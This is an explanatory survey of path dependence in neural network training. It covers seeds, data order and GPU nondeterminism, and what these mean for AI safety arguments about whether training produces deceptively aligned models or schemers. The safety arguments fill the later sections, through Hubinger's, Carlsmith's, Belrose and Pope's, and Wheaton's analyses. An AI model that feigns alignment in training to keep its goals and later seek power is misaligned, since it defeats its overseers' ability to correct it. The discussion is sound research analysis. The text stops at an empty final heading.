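# Path dependence of training outcomes across random seeds and data orderings

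## What path dependence in training means

In machine learning, path dependence is the sensitivity of a trained model's behavior to the details of its training. Training a neural network twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers used, produces two different networks. They usually score about the same on test inputs that resemble the training data, but they may disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still dispute how often this happens and what determines it.

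The term "path dependence" comes from the study of economic and political history, where it first meant that a small early advantage or a few chance shocks could alter the course of events. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that it had become a trendy way to say that history matters, and separated the claims that people had lumped together under it. Machine learning needs the same distinctions, because people in the field use the term for at least three different things.

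### Gradient descent and its random draws

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the desired ones. Computing the loss on all the data at every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes a small batch of examples instead, works out in which direction the weights should move for the loss on that batch to fall fastest, moves them a short way, and goes on to the next batch:

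θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights after t steps, Bₜ is the current batch, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss increases fastest) and η is the step size. An epoch is one pass through the data. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) write a whole run as one function from the starting weights θ₀ and a sequence of random influences ξ₁, …, ξ_T to the final weights θ_T, so these two inputs fully determine the outcome.

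A random seed is the number from which the software generates these random draws. Programmers typically set it once, at the start. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), the seed then controls a simple network's initial weights, the reshuffling of the data before each epoch, and dropout, which sets some units' outputs to zero at random during training to prevent overfitting. Training an image classifier often also involves random crops and flips of the pictures.

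A seed alone does not fully determine the randomness in a training run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed, because each platform has its own generator. With conventional data loaders, changing the number of machines also changes the order of the batches.

Rounding is another source of randomness. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums across thousands of parallel units. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese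 language model, attributes most of this randomness to instructions that let parallel units add to a shared total in no fixed order. The differences are tiny at first. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) held every other source of randomness constant. Repeated runs on ordinary processors gave identical predictions, while on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps.

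Engineers can now remove this noise. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, report that doing so reduced speed by about 15% with the GPU library they tested. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic training code with minimal overhead, and Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model of 1.6 billion weights so that outsiders can reproduce any single step, bit for bit, on different hardware. Removing the noise makes a run repeatable, which is useful for debugging and auditing, but it doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

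The evidence is mixed on whether hardware noise matters for the finished model. Among the small image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, two networks that differed only through GPU noise disagreed on 10.5% of test images, compared with 10.7% for two networks with different initial weights. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator 24 times with the same seed. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but a standard quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seed also varied. The score may vary so little partly because it is a statistic over 50,000 generated images, and networks can disagree on many individual cases while their averages match. Either way, the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave, which is what path dependence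 as defined above is about.

### Many functions fit the same data

Training data are always consistent with more than one function, so random draws can affect which one a network learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules therefore classify every training picture correctly: one uses shape, one uses the number of white pixels, and one uses location.

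The three rules give the same answers on new pictures made in the same way as the training set. Such pictures are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source and have the same regularities. Out-of-distribution pictures differ systematically from the training data, and the rules disagree on them. For example, the shape rule labels a star at the top left as a star, but the location rule labels it as a moon. The rule that counts pixels fails on pictures with objects of random size.

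Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, and it learned the location rule. People would mostly have used shape. The training data favored neither rule, so the result came from inductive bias, the usual name for whatever makes training more likely to produce one function than others that fit the data equally well. Architecture is part of this bias, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. Path dependence is about how far the seed, small details of the setup, and what the network happened to learn first determine whatever the data and architecture leave open.

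### The definition of Hebbar and Hubinger

The discussion of path dependence in AI safety largely goes back to a 2022 forum post by Hebbar and Hubinger. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how strongly a model's behavior depends on the details of its training and the course that training takes, and it describes two extremes. At maximum path dependence, the outcome depends on which circuits (groups of weights that together carry out part of the task) form early. These circuits differ from run to run, and later training builds on them without ever deleting them. At minimum path dependence, different runs and similar setups all produce the same outcome. Late training often replaces early circuits with better ones, so the order in which they formed doesn't matter.

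Between the extremes lie eight properties, which Hebbar and Hubinger treat as separate empirical questions:

- How much do models from different seeds differ, both in how they generalize and in their internals?
- How much does the final model change if the setup changes slightly, as it would if two laboratories followed the same broad approach with different implementation details?
- Where models differ, do they lie along a spectrum or fall into a few distinct clusters? In a clustered case, a model might answer "yes" to all five of a set of related questions or "no" to all five, and never anything in between.
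- Are the clusters stable, so that a model enters one early, stays there, and returns to it after a slight nudge?
- Can someone who inspects a model halfway through training predict how it will turn out?
- How strongly do early interventions, such as a little adversarial training, affect the end result?
- Do early circuits survive?
- Does the inductive bias have a closed form? If it does, one can look at two candidate solutions and tell which of them training will favor, for instance by counting their parts. If not, one has to work through training stage by stage.

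Hebbar and Hubinger group these properties because they "hypothesize without proof" that the properties go together, and they guess that a "general factor of path dependence" is behind them. They are also unsure about part of their scheme. A single scale from low to high assumes that when the middle of a run predicts its end well, other runs predict it badly, and vice versa. But it is easy to imagine training that goes through the same stages every time and settles early. Both predictions would then succeed, and it is unclear where such a process belongs on the scale.

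Robert Kirk objected in the comments to the idea of a high or low path-dependence "world". He argued that path dependence is a property of each training process, since some processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not, and that people might even choose it on purpose. Hubinger agreed. Kirk also pointed out that one clear difference between two runs is enough to establish some path dependence, while showing its absence requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Path dependence matters more than the star-and-moon example suggests, because arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve some other goal later, often depend on how path-dependent training is.

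### Three senses of the term

A training recipe is everything fixed before a run starts, except the random draws: architecture, data, optimizer and schedule. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, uses much the same division and treats each run as one draw from the distribution of models that the recipe induces. We call this the outcome distribution.

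*Spread across runs* means that one recipe with different seeds ends in models that behave differently. It describes the width of the outcome distribution.

*Recipe sensitivity* means that a small change to the recipe shifts the outcome distribution. If the software reshuffles the examples at random, the particular order belongs to the seed, but changing the rule for ordering them changes the recipe. Such a change can have large effects, at least on some tasks. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports a task on which networks with randomly sampled data generalize only after a long delay (called grokking), while structured ordering removes the delay entirely. Even one arbitrary shuffle, kept fixed throughout training, was enough to make the network generalize.

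*History dependence* means that what a model learned or went through earlier still shapes it after later training has become identical. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a weaker condition. Training has memory, on their definition, if the next update Δθₜ depends on the history Hₜ even when one already knows the current weights and the current batch:

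P(Δθₜ | θₜ, Bₜ, Hₜ) ≠ P(Δθₜ | θₜ, Bₜ)

Nearly every modern optimizer meets this condition, because it keeps running averages of past gradients. Much of that memory is short. The influence of an old gradient halves every log 0.5 / log β steps, where β is the decay rate of the average, or about seven steps for the common value β = 0.9. The weights can preserve the effects of past updates much longer. Applying update A before update B can produce different weights than applying B before A, and the run may then continue from a different region and never return. History dependence concerns whether it returns. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis find that the field has no standard way to measure how much each source of memory contributes.

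### Why spread is compatible with one fixed distribution

A difference between two seeds does not prove that the path matters or that no fixed prior could describe the result. A prior, here, is an assumed probability distribution over the functions a network might compute, stated without reference to the course of training. The posterior is the distribution obtained by discarding the functions that do not fit the training data and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one.

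In the stars and moons example, suppose the prior gives 6% to the location rule, 3% to the pixel-counting rule, 1% to the shape rule and the other 90% to functions that get some training picture wrong (these numbers are invented). Ruling out those functions leaves a posterior of 60%, 30% and 10%. If each run is an independent draw from this posterior, two runs follow the same rule with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. More than half of all pairs of seeds would therefore disagree out of distribution, even though every run draws from the same fixed distribution.

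Real networks can behave much like this. Jordan trained small image classifiers 60,000 times with the same recipe. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, like flips of two biased coins, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs; the actual figure was 21.83%. Independence held well across the test set for fully trained networks, but not for short training runs. It also failed when the test data differed systematically from the training data, which is the case that matters most here. If models fall into clusters out of distribution, their answers are no longer independent, because one hidden choice of rule determines many answers at once. A fixed distribution over rules can also produce this correlation.

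Every training recipe has some distribution of outcomes, because one can run it many times and count the results. The substantive claim is that a prior, stated in advance and conditioned on the data, gives the right frequencies. Variation between runs of the same recipe cannot by itself refute that claim, but a change in the frequencies when the recipe changes can. Suppose that showing the small moons first changed the frequencies from 60/30/10 to 20/30/50. The data would be the same in both cases, so no single prior conditioned only on the data could match both sets of frequencies.

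Strong dependence on early events *within* a run does not prove that the outcomes *across* runs lack a simple description. The Pólya urn shows this, although an urn is not a neural network. It is the best known of the urns of colored balls that Page uses to separate kinds of dependence on the past. The urn starts with one maroon and one brown ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same color. The share of maroon balls settles at a different value in each run, and early draws have a lasting influence. If the first ball drawn is maroon, the expected final share of maroon rises from one half to two thirds. Yet across runs, every final share between zero and one is equally likely.

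### Why agreement between seeds is not enough

Similar results across random seeds don't rule out path dependence. In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one reader offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because people replicate training results all the time. Another replied that 99.9999999999999% of random initializations could lead to the same end state while a mild intervention reliably leads to a different one. Random initialization would then reach a different end state only about once in 2⁵⁰ runs, but a deliberate intervention can supply those 50 bits of selection with little effort.

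The figure is hypothetical, but the reply included a demonstration on a toy website. A two-layer network, 500 units wide, learned to separate two groups of points. It learned one boundary when trained normally and another when trained with an L1 regularizer, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. When the penalty applied for only about the first 100 steps, the network reached a third boundary and kept it through at least 5,000 further steps of normal training. This is a single toy case, and longer training might have erased the effect. Still, it shows both recipe sensitivity and history dependence, because a change to early training affected the boundary long after training had returned to normal.

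The first reader accepted that such nudges very probably work but declined to call this path dependence, because the path hardly matters over the seeds that the recipe draws. So the two readers agreed about how the networks behave and disagreed only about whether to call it path dependence. The distinction matters in practice to anyone who measures only spread. If the alternative end state had a chance of one in 10¹⁵ per seed, Jordan's 60,000 runs would have had less than one chance in ten billion of producing it even once.

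## Arguments about deception that treat training as a draw from a prior

A deceptively aligned model can behave identically to an aligned one throughout training, because it acts aligned to keep training from changing its goal. Hubinger (2022) concludes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, that nobody can tell the two apart by watching them in training.

More varied training examples help against simpler mistakes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained with the coin always at the right edge of the level learned to run right instead of to get the coin. Trainers can fix this by moving the coin. A deceptive model, however, would notice what the new examples require and comply. Hubinger expects that traps (fake opportunities to misbehave) would catch some early deceptive models, but retraining a model that falls for one might only make it more cautious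 about when to misbehave.

If behavior doesn't determine which model training produces, that leaves inductive bias, as in the stars and moons example. Arguments that training is likely or unlikely to produce a deceptive model are both about whether inductive bias favors that model over the alternatives.

### The common form

Many of these arguments share a structure that their proponents rarely write out. Let F be the set of functions that fit the training data, and let p(f) be the prior weight of a function f. The premise is that each training run is a draw from the posterior, so it returns each f in F with probability

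P(f) = p(f) / Σ p(g), summing over all g in F

A deceptive model computes a different function from an aligned one, since the two act differently once a real opportunity comes up. Let C be the deceptive functions within F. Then

P(deception) = Σ P(f), summing over all f in C = w

The chance of deception is w, the share of the remaining prior weight that belongs to deceptive functions. Someone who thinks deception is unlikely can use the same form of argument with a small w.

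Hubinger expresses the gap in bits and guesses that alignment is "some number of bits underwater". One way to make this precise is to call the gap k bits if deceptive functions have 2ᵏ times the total weight of all the others. For k = 10, w is 1024/1025, or about 99.9%. Any change to training that multiplied the odds of a non-deceptive model by 1024 would then make the two outcomes equally likely. Hubinger thinks something like ensembling (combining several models) might be enough for a gap of this size, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

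In a stricter version of the argument, training always returns the function with the most weight instead of sampling, so the chance of deception is zero or one. Variation in outcomes across runs would refute this version but, as with the stars and moons, not the sampling version. Recipe sensitivity is a problem for both versions. One could give each recipe its own prior, but then an estimate of w for one recipe would be of little use in estimating w for the next. History dependence is also a problem for both, because the formula gives the same w whatever order the model learned things in.

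### Hubinger's analysis for low path dependence

Hubinger makes the argument twice because he thinks inductive biases are too poorly understood to rely on a single account of them. His low path dependence scenario, in which all runs end in essentially the same simple solution, is close to the strict version above. In this scenario, he can compare finished models without considering how training produced them.

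He assumes that training has become demanding enough that a model must fully understand the trainers' goal to do well. Three classes of model qualify, and he explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God is looking for humans who follow the Bible:

- An internally aligned model has the trainers' goal built in. Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he wants exactly what God wants.
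- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the trainers want and doing it. Martin Luther studies the Bible to learn what it asks of him.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated goal. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

Hubinger first compares the models by simplicity, by which he means the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm. As a first pass, he counts the ways to be each kind of model. There is only one way to be Christ, but there are several ways to be Luther, who can point to different but equivalent Bibles, and a huge number of ways to be Pascal, who can care about anything as long as he cares about it over the long term.

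He then makes the count more concrete by splitting a model into three parts:

length(model) = length(world model) + length(search procedure) + length(objective)

All three classes need about the same world model and search procedure, so only the objective makes a difference. The internally aligned model has to contain the trainers' whole goal. The corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that picks out that goal correctly in every situation. The deceptive model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. Suppose, for illustration, these take 500, 200 and 50 bits. Under a prior that halves the weight with every extra bit, the deceptive model has 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the corrigible one. A more complicated training goal would raise the first two numbers but not the third.

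The second comparison is by speed, and here the deceptive model loses. Each time it acts, it has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should play along for now. Hubinger finds some hope in this, but not much, because he thinks that a strong bias towards speed makes for bad models. His evidence is a set of language models of different sizes trained on a translation task. The smallest ones that fit the training data almost perfectly had the worst test loss on the whole graph. Developers who want better generalization will therefore move towards simplicity, he predicts, and so towards deception. (Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, relays an objection from Rohin Shah that current models don't fit their training data in the first place.)

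The conclusion for this world is that training produces a deceptive model by default. Recipe sensitivity and history dependence would both undermine this conclusion, because the argument for it compares only finished models. Spread across runs would undermine the claim that every run ends in the same place, but the simplicity comparison could still be used to estimate how often runs end in deception.

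### Hubinger's analysis for high path dependence

If different runs can end in very different models, comparing the final models is not enough, so Hubinger considers how many separate changes it takes to reach each class of model and how much each change improves performance. Gradient descent follows the steepest improvement, so it is more likely to take a short path with large gains than a long one with small gains.

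All three routes start from a model that has some knowledge of the world and has learned rough proxies for the trainers' goal, such as running right in CoinRun.

For the model to become internally aligned, its proxies would have to become perfect before it understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely for a complicated goal, because improving a proxy brings diminishing returns and, for hard tasks, most of the early gains come from understanding the world. He points out that developers use far more computing power on pretraining, which mostly improves the model's understanding of the world, than on fine-tuning, which mostly improves the proxies.

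Corrigible alignment doesn't need this unusual order. The model first learns what its trainers want as a fact about the world, and gradient descent then replaces the proxies with a pointer to that fact. The pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but sometimes it will follow a human. Learning that the human is not its mother doesn't help, because the duckling never cared about its mother as such. Each error in the pointer lowers performance and needs another correction, so this route is long as well.

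The decisive step toward deception comes when gradient descent turns a short-term proxy into a long-term goal. For example, a model that cares about gold coins in this episode comes to care about them forever. If it already understands training, it can work out that doing what the trainers want now will let it collect coins later. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows, and gradient descent has no pointer to correct. After that, nothing except regularization pushes gradient descent to change the goal, because a model that wanted stamps instead would perform equally well.

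Hubinger therefore expects deception here too. He leans slightly towards thinking that low path dependence describes machine learning better than high path dependence, but he considers both realistic possibilities and says the truth may lie in between. His evidence for low path dependence includes experiments by Mingard and colleagues that compare gradient descent with random sampling.

This second analysis requires history dependence, since the goal a model has when it becomes deceptive must survive the rest of training. Recipe sensitivity would undermine it, because a different recipe could change the order of the steps or their gains. Spread would also weaken it, because Hubinger estimates the probability of each class from the single route he finds most plausible. He says that a proper analysis would add up the probabilities of all the routes, and his shortcut becomes worse the more the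 routes vary between seeds.

The conclusion is the same in both worlds, but they differ in practice. Hubinger argues that with high path dependence, one could inspect a model early, while it still has crude proxies and no reason to hide them, and steer it from there.

### Carlsmith on the path and the final properties

Carlsmith discusses many of the same arguments but is less confident. He calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He gives a subjective probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation.

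He doesn't want to put much weight on the notion of path dependence, because he doesn't want to assume, as Hebbar and Hubinger did, that its various properties go together. Instead, he asks separately whether another random initialization would give an importantly different result, whether a slightly different version of the training process would, and whether it matters that gradient descent has to build a model up in a certain order, when jumping straight to the end might have produced a different one.

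The first two questions correspond to spread and recipe sensitivity. The third is close to history dependence but not the same. Every run might pass through the same stages and reach the same model, so comparing runs would show no difference, even though a process that could skip those stages would have reached a different model. Carlsmith's analogy is evolution, which has apparently had great difficulty producing wheels, perhaps because each intermediate step has to be a working animal.

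Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data can generalize very differently, which Hubinger counts as a sign of high path dependence. Carlsmith observes that random sampling from a fixed distribution could produce the same differences. Conversely, runs might all converge on one algorithm because they had to build it in the same order.

Carlsmith therefore sorts the arguments by whether they concern the path that training takes or the final properties of the model. His main example of the latter is the counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X, unless there is some strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, it goes like this:

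1. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as getting gold coins in the current episode or getting reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. So more of the possible models that perform well are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training probably produces a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't endorse it. The last step treats all individual models as equally likely, but training may favor one class of models over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Even a huge imbalance may be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of candidates.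 Then 100 steps' worth of selection for non-schemers would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

He finds a "hazy" version more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is unprincipled. It is also unclear what would refute it, since it doesn't specify a distribution. Recipe sensitivity and history dependence would undermine the strict argument, as they would the common form, but spread alone would not.

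When Carlsmith compares final properties directly, his best guess is that they favor non-schemers. He imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence per input, where deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of the computation. Storing a more complicated goal might take a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%. If equal fractions of computation and parameters matter about equally, the extra reasoning outweighs the savings from a simpler goal. He calls the calculation very rough, and noise could easily swamp differences this small.

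Carlsmith therefore worries more about a world where the path matters, which he guesses is the world we are in. He thinks the most likely way to get a schemer is for training to happen upon a schemer-like goal early and get stuck there, even though a non-schemer would have done better in a direct comparison. History dependence makes this possible, so evidence against it would undermine the argument. Carlsmith would consider such evidence fairly good news, but it would leave Hubinger's conclusion unchanged.

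He also questions the decisive step in Hubinger's route to deception. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of the report published separately, Carlsmith points out that gradient descent can't go directly from a goal of getting coins in this episode to a goal of getting coins forever, because it makes tiny changes and each has to improve performance. Slightly lengthening the model's time horizon may bring none of the benefits of scheming. Carlsmith considers this objection relatively strong but not decisive, since a network with very many weights might still offer a gradual route.

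### Belrose and Pope against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both the strict and the hazy version. They construct a parallel argument for a conclusion known to be false, that training should produce networks that merely memorize their training data. According to this argument, there are more ways to memorize than to generalize, because a network that generalizes has to do something specific on new inputs, while one that memorizes can do anything on them.

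Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set has 992 problems. The number of functions that fit the training set is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

The share of these functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Yet real networks trained on this task generalize. Networks can also represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. These networks were often close in weight space to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

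Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would make every event 50% likely. Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks store a goal in a separate part, as Hubinger's three-part split requires. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

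Hubinger replied in the comments that they should have counted the programs, or the settings of a network's weights, that implement each function, and that a simple function has many more of these. In a memory of 1,000 bits (the numbers are again invented), a rule for addition that takes up 100 bits leaves the other 900 free to hold anything, which gives 2⁹⁰⁰ settings that all add correctly. A table of memorized answers that takes up 600 bits leaves only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings. By this count, the rule has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings as the table, so the network should generalize. Another commenter concluded that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing in general, because a shorter description leaves more bits free.

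This reply seems right, since the addition example refutes a uniform prior over functions but not one that gives simple functions more weight. But with unequal weights, the number of possible goals is not enough to draw a conclusion, and one also needs to know how much weight a real network's parameters give to each class. Hubinger conceded in the same discussion that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to work this out. So w is still unknown, and both sides are relying on intuitions about it.

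None of the three senses of path dependence would justify the uniform count, but they matter for Belrose and Pope's own estimate, which relies on the observation that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way people want. Spread across runs would weaken that inference if networks with the same test score behaved differently out of distribution. Recipe sensitivity would also weaken it, because the networks that have generalized well so far came from recipes that future developers may not use.

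### Wheaton on the order of learning

Wheaton bases his argument that deception is unlikely on the order in which a model develops four properties, not on a prior over finished models. To be deceptive, a model must pursue goals, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is a model in training. Wheaton thinks the orders that would lead to deception are so unlikely that he puts the chance of deception below 1% for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society.

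Pretraining on text first teaches a model concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically, but puts little pressure on it to develop long-term goals, because the loss scores each predicted word separately. Fine-tuning then starts with a model that already has the relevant concepts. Some training examples will reward the trainers' goal and penalize the model's current proxy goal. A model without long-term goals has no motive to fake its behavior on these examples, so they correct the goal itself. By the time the model develops long-term goals, it is already pursuing what the trainers intended.

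Wheaton and Hubinger disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both expect a model to learn a lot about the world, including what its trainers want, before its goals are accurate. Hubinger then expects gradient descent to extend a flawed proxy into a long-term goal, because correcting the goal to point to what the trainers want takes so many steps. Wheaton expects gradient descent to make that correction, because the model already has the concept its goal needs to point to. Like Carlsmith, he also objects that gradient descent moves in small steps, and a slightly longer horizon distracts the model from the current task without being enough to make deception worthwhile.

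Recipe sensitivity is the main threat to this argument. Wheaton assumes that developers will begin fine-tuning with short tasks, but a recipe that rewarded success over long periods from the start could reverse the order in which the model learns a good goal and longer-term planning. Spread across seeds would also undermine the argument, since even a recipe that usually produces the safe order would sometimes produce the dangerous one. However, the argument requires history dependence, because learning the good goal first offers little protection if the later training that lengthens the model's plans can overwrite that goal.

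## Tests of whether gradient descent behaves like random sampling

Estimating the chance of deception from a prior requires assuming that training produces functions in proportion to their prior weight. Researchers have tested this assumption by training many networks and comparing the functions they learn with the functions that random weights produce. In the most detailed test, the two matched closely, which is the best evidence that a trained network behaves like a draw from a fixed distribution.

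### Two probabilities for one function

The prior in these tests, P(f), is the probability that a randomly initialized network computes the function f before training. It is far from uniform because vastly more weight settings produce some functions than others.

If random weights fit the training set S, the chance that they compute f is the posterior, as in the stars-and-moons example:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

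where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S, and the B stands for Bayesian. The other probability, P_SGD(f|S), is the chance that a network trained on S by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends up computing f. If the two were equal for every f, gradient descent would add no bias of its own. It would just be a fast way of finding random weights that happen to fit.

### How Mingard and colleagues measured them

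In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated both probabilities for the same networks and data. To make functions countable, they identified each one by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 examples. Every task had two classes, so a network that fits the training data corresponds to one of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible strings of 100 zeros and ones.

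To estimate P_SGD, they trained a network from fresh random weights, stopped after the first epoch in which it classified every training example correctly, and recorded its string. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times per experiment and counted how often each string came up.

Brute-force sampling can't estimate P_B, because random weights almost never fit 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs correlate. Conditioning a Gaussian on known values is a standard calculation, so one can set the outputs on the training images to their labels (−1 or +1), sample the outputs on the test images, and use their signs as the predicted classes. This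 works for squared-error loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a second approximation.

| Network | Data | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | Handwritten digits (MNIST), even or odd | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fully connected and convolutional | Pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), in two groups | 10,000 | 100 |
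| LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | Film reviews, positive or negative | 45,000 | 50 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units | Measurements of the ionosphere | 301 | 50 |

The main experiment used the digits, with a million training runs and a million samples from the Gaussian process. Out of 10³⁰ possible functions, the same few tens accounted for 90% of both the training runs and the random samples. For these functions, the probability of being found by training (P_SGD) and the probability of being drawn by random sampling (P_B) typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a P_B of about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random samples.

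A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, the unit Hubinger uses for the gap between deceptive and other functions. If agreement within a factor of ten also held for functions of that kind, errors in opposite directions could shrink a 10-bit gap between two of them by about 6.6 bits at most, which would not reverse it.

Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations with P_B for four variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight, including the widely used Adam. Training for 64 more epochs after the network had fitted the data made little difference. The correlation was weaker but still clear for the film reviews and the ionosphere data. In one comparison that comes close to a prediction, adding max-pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image) to the convolutional network made its most accurate function more likely under random sampling, and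 training then found that function more often too.

### Why the two might agree

Mingard and colleagues explain the match by relating the volume of weight space a function occupies to the size of the region from which gradient descent flows towards it. A function with a high P_B occupies a large volume. If volumes vary over dozens of orders of magnitude, a larger volume will usually come with a larger region of attraction. They compare this to the evolution of RNA, where the shapes that random sequences produce most often also tend to be the ones evolution reaches first.

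The explanation implies that the match should weaken when the prior is less lopsided, and it does. With 20% of the digit labels replaced by random ones, P_B spread over far more functions. Trained networks had a mean error of 13.4% on a test set of 50, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found covered 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the trained networks computed functions that random sampling had not produced.

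This matters for safety arguments that rely on a prior. Gradient descent seems to find a function that occupies far more volume in parameter space than its alternatives, but when several functions have comparable volumes, the details of training can affect which one is learned. Nobody knows which case applies to aligned and deceptive models.

### Second order differences

Mingard and colleagues write that P_B is the "first order determinant" of P_SGD, but that second order differences remain and depend on the training settings. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, for example, the mean error on the digits rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate lowered the error at 512 to 2.14%. With squared error loss, larger batches did better. The choice of optimizer also made a difference. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions over functions, as did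 RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

P_B does not include batch size or optimizer, so it cannot account for any of this. These effects show recipe sensitivity, but they are small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. Whether they matter depends on the question. Mingard and colleagues mainly want to know why networks with far more weights than training examples generalize at all, which they distinguish from how tuning improves a network that already generalizes. Doubling the error rate hardly affects their answer to the first question. But a factor of two or ten might be most of what matters to someone who wants to know how often training returns one particular kind of bad model.

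### What the match does not cover

The networks are tiny by current standards, and the tasks have only two classes. Mingard and colleagues also modeled random sampling using infinitely wide networks, and they cite earlier work that found larger differences between training and random sampling when it approximated networks of finite width. In the cross-entropy experiments, they calculated P_B only for functions that the optimizer had found, so the comparison would miss any function that random sampling favors but training never reaches. The squared-error experiments are stronger evidence because they sampled functions independently from training and from random sampling.

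The test set is another limit, because two networks count as the same function if they agree on 100 in-distribution images, even if they differ on other inputs. A network that follows the shape rule for stars and moons would count as identical to one that follows the location rule. Larger test sets quickly become impractical, since doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required.

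These experiments can also measure little about rare functions. If training returns a function once in ten million runs, a million runs have only about a 10% chance of producing it. There is also some evidence that SGD and random sampling agree less on uncommon functions. In the main experiment, 913 functions appeared in both samples. They covered 99.96% of the random samples but 97.70% of the training runs, so about 23,000 runs ended in functions absent from a million random samples. If two samples of equal size came from the same distribution, each should have about the same share of results absent from the other. Here the share is 2.3% for training runs and 0.04% for random samples, so SGD spreads more of its probability over uncommon functions than random sampling does, and a safety guarantee may depend on those functions.

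### Guess and Check

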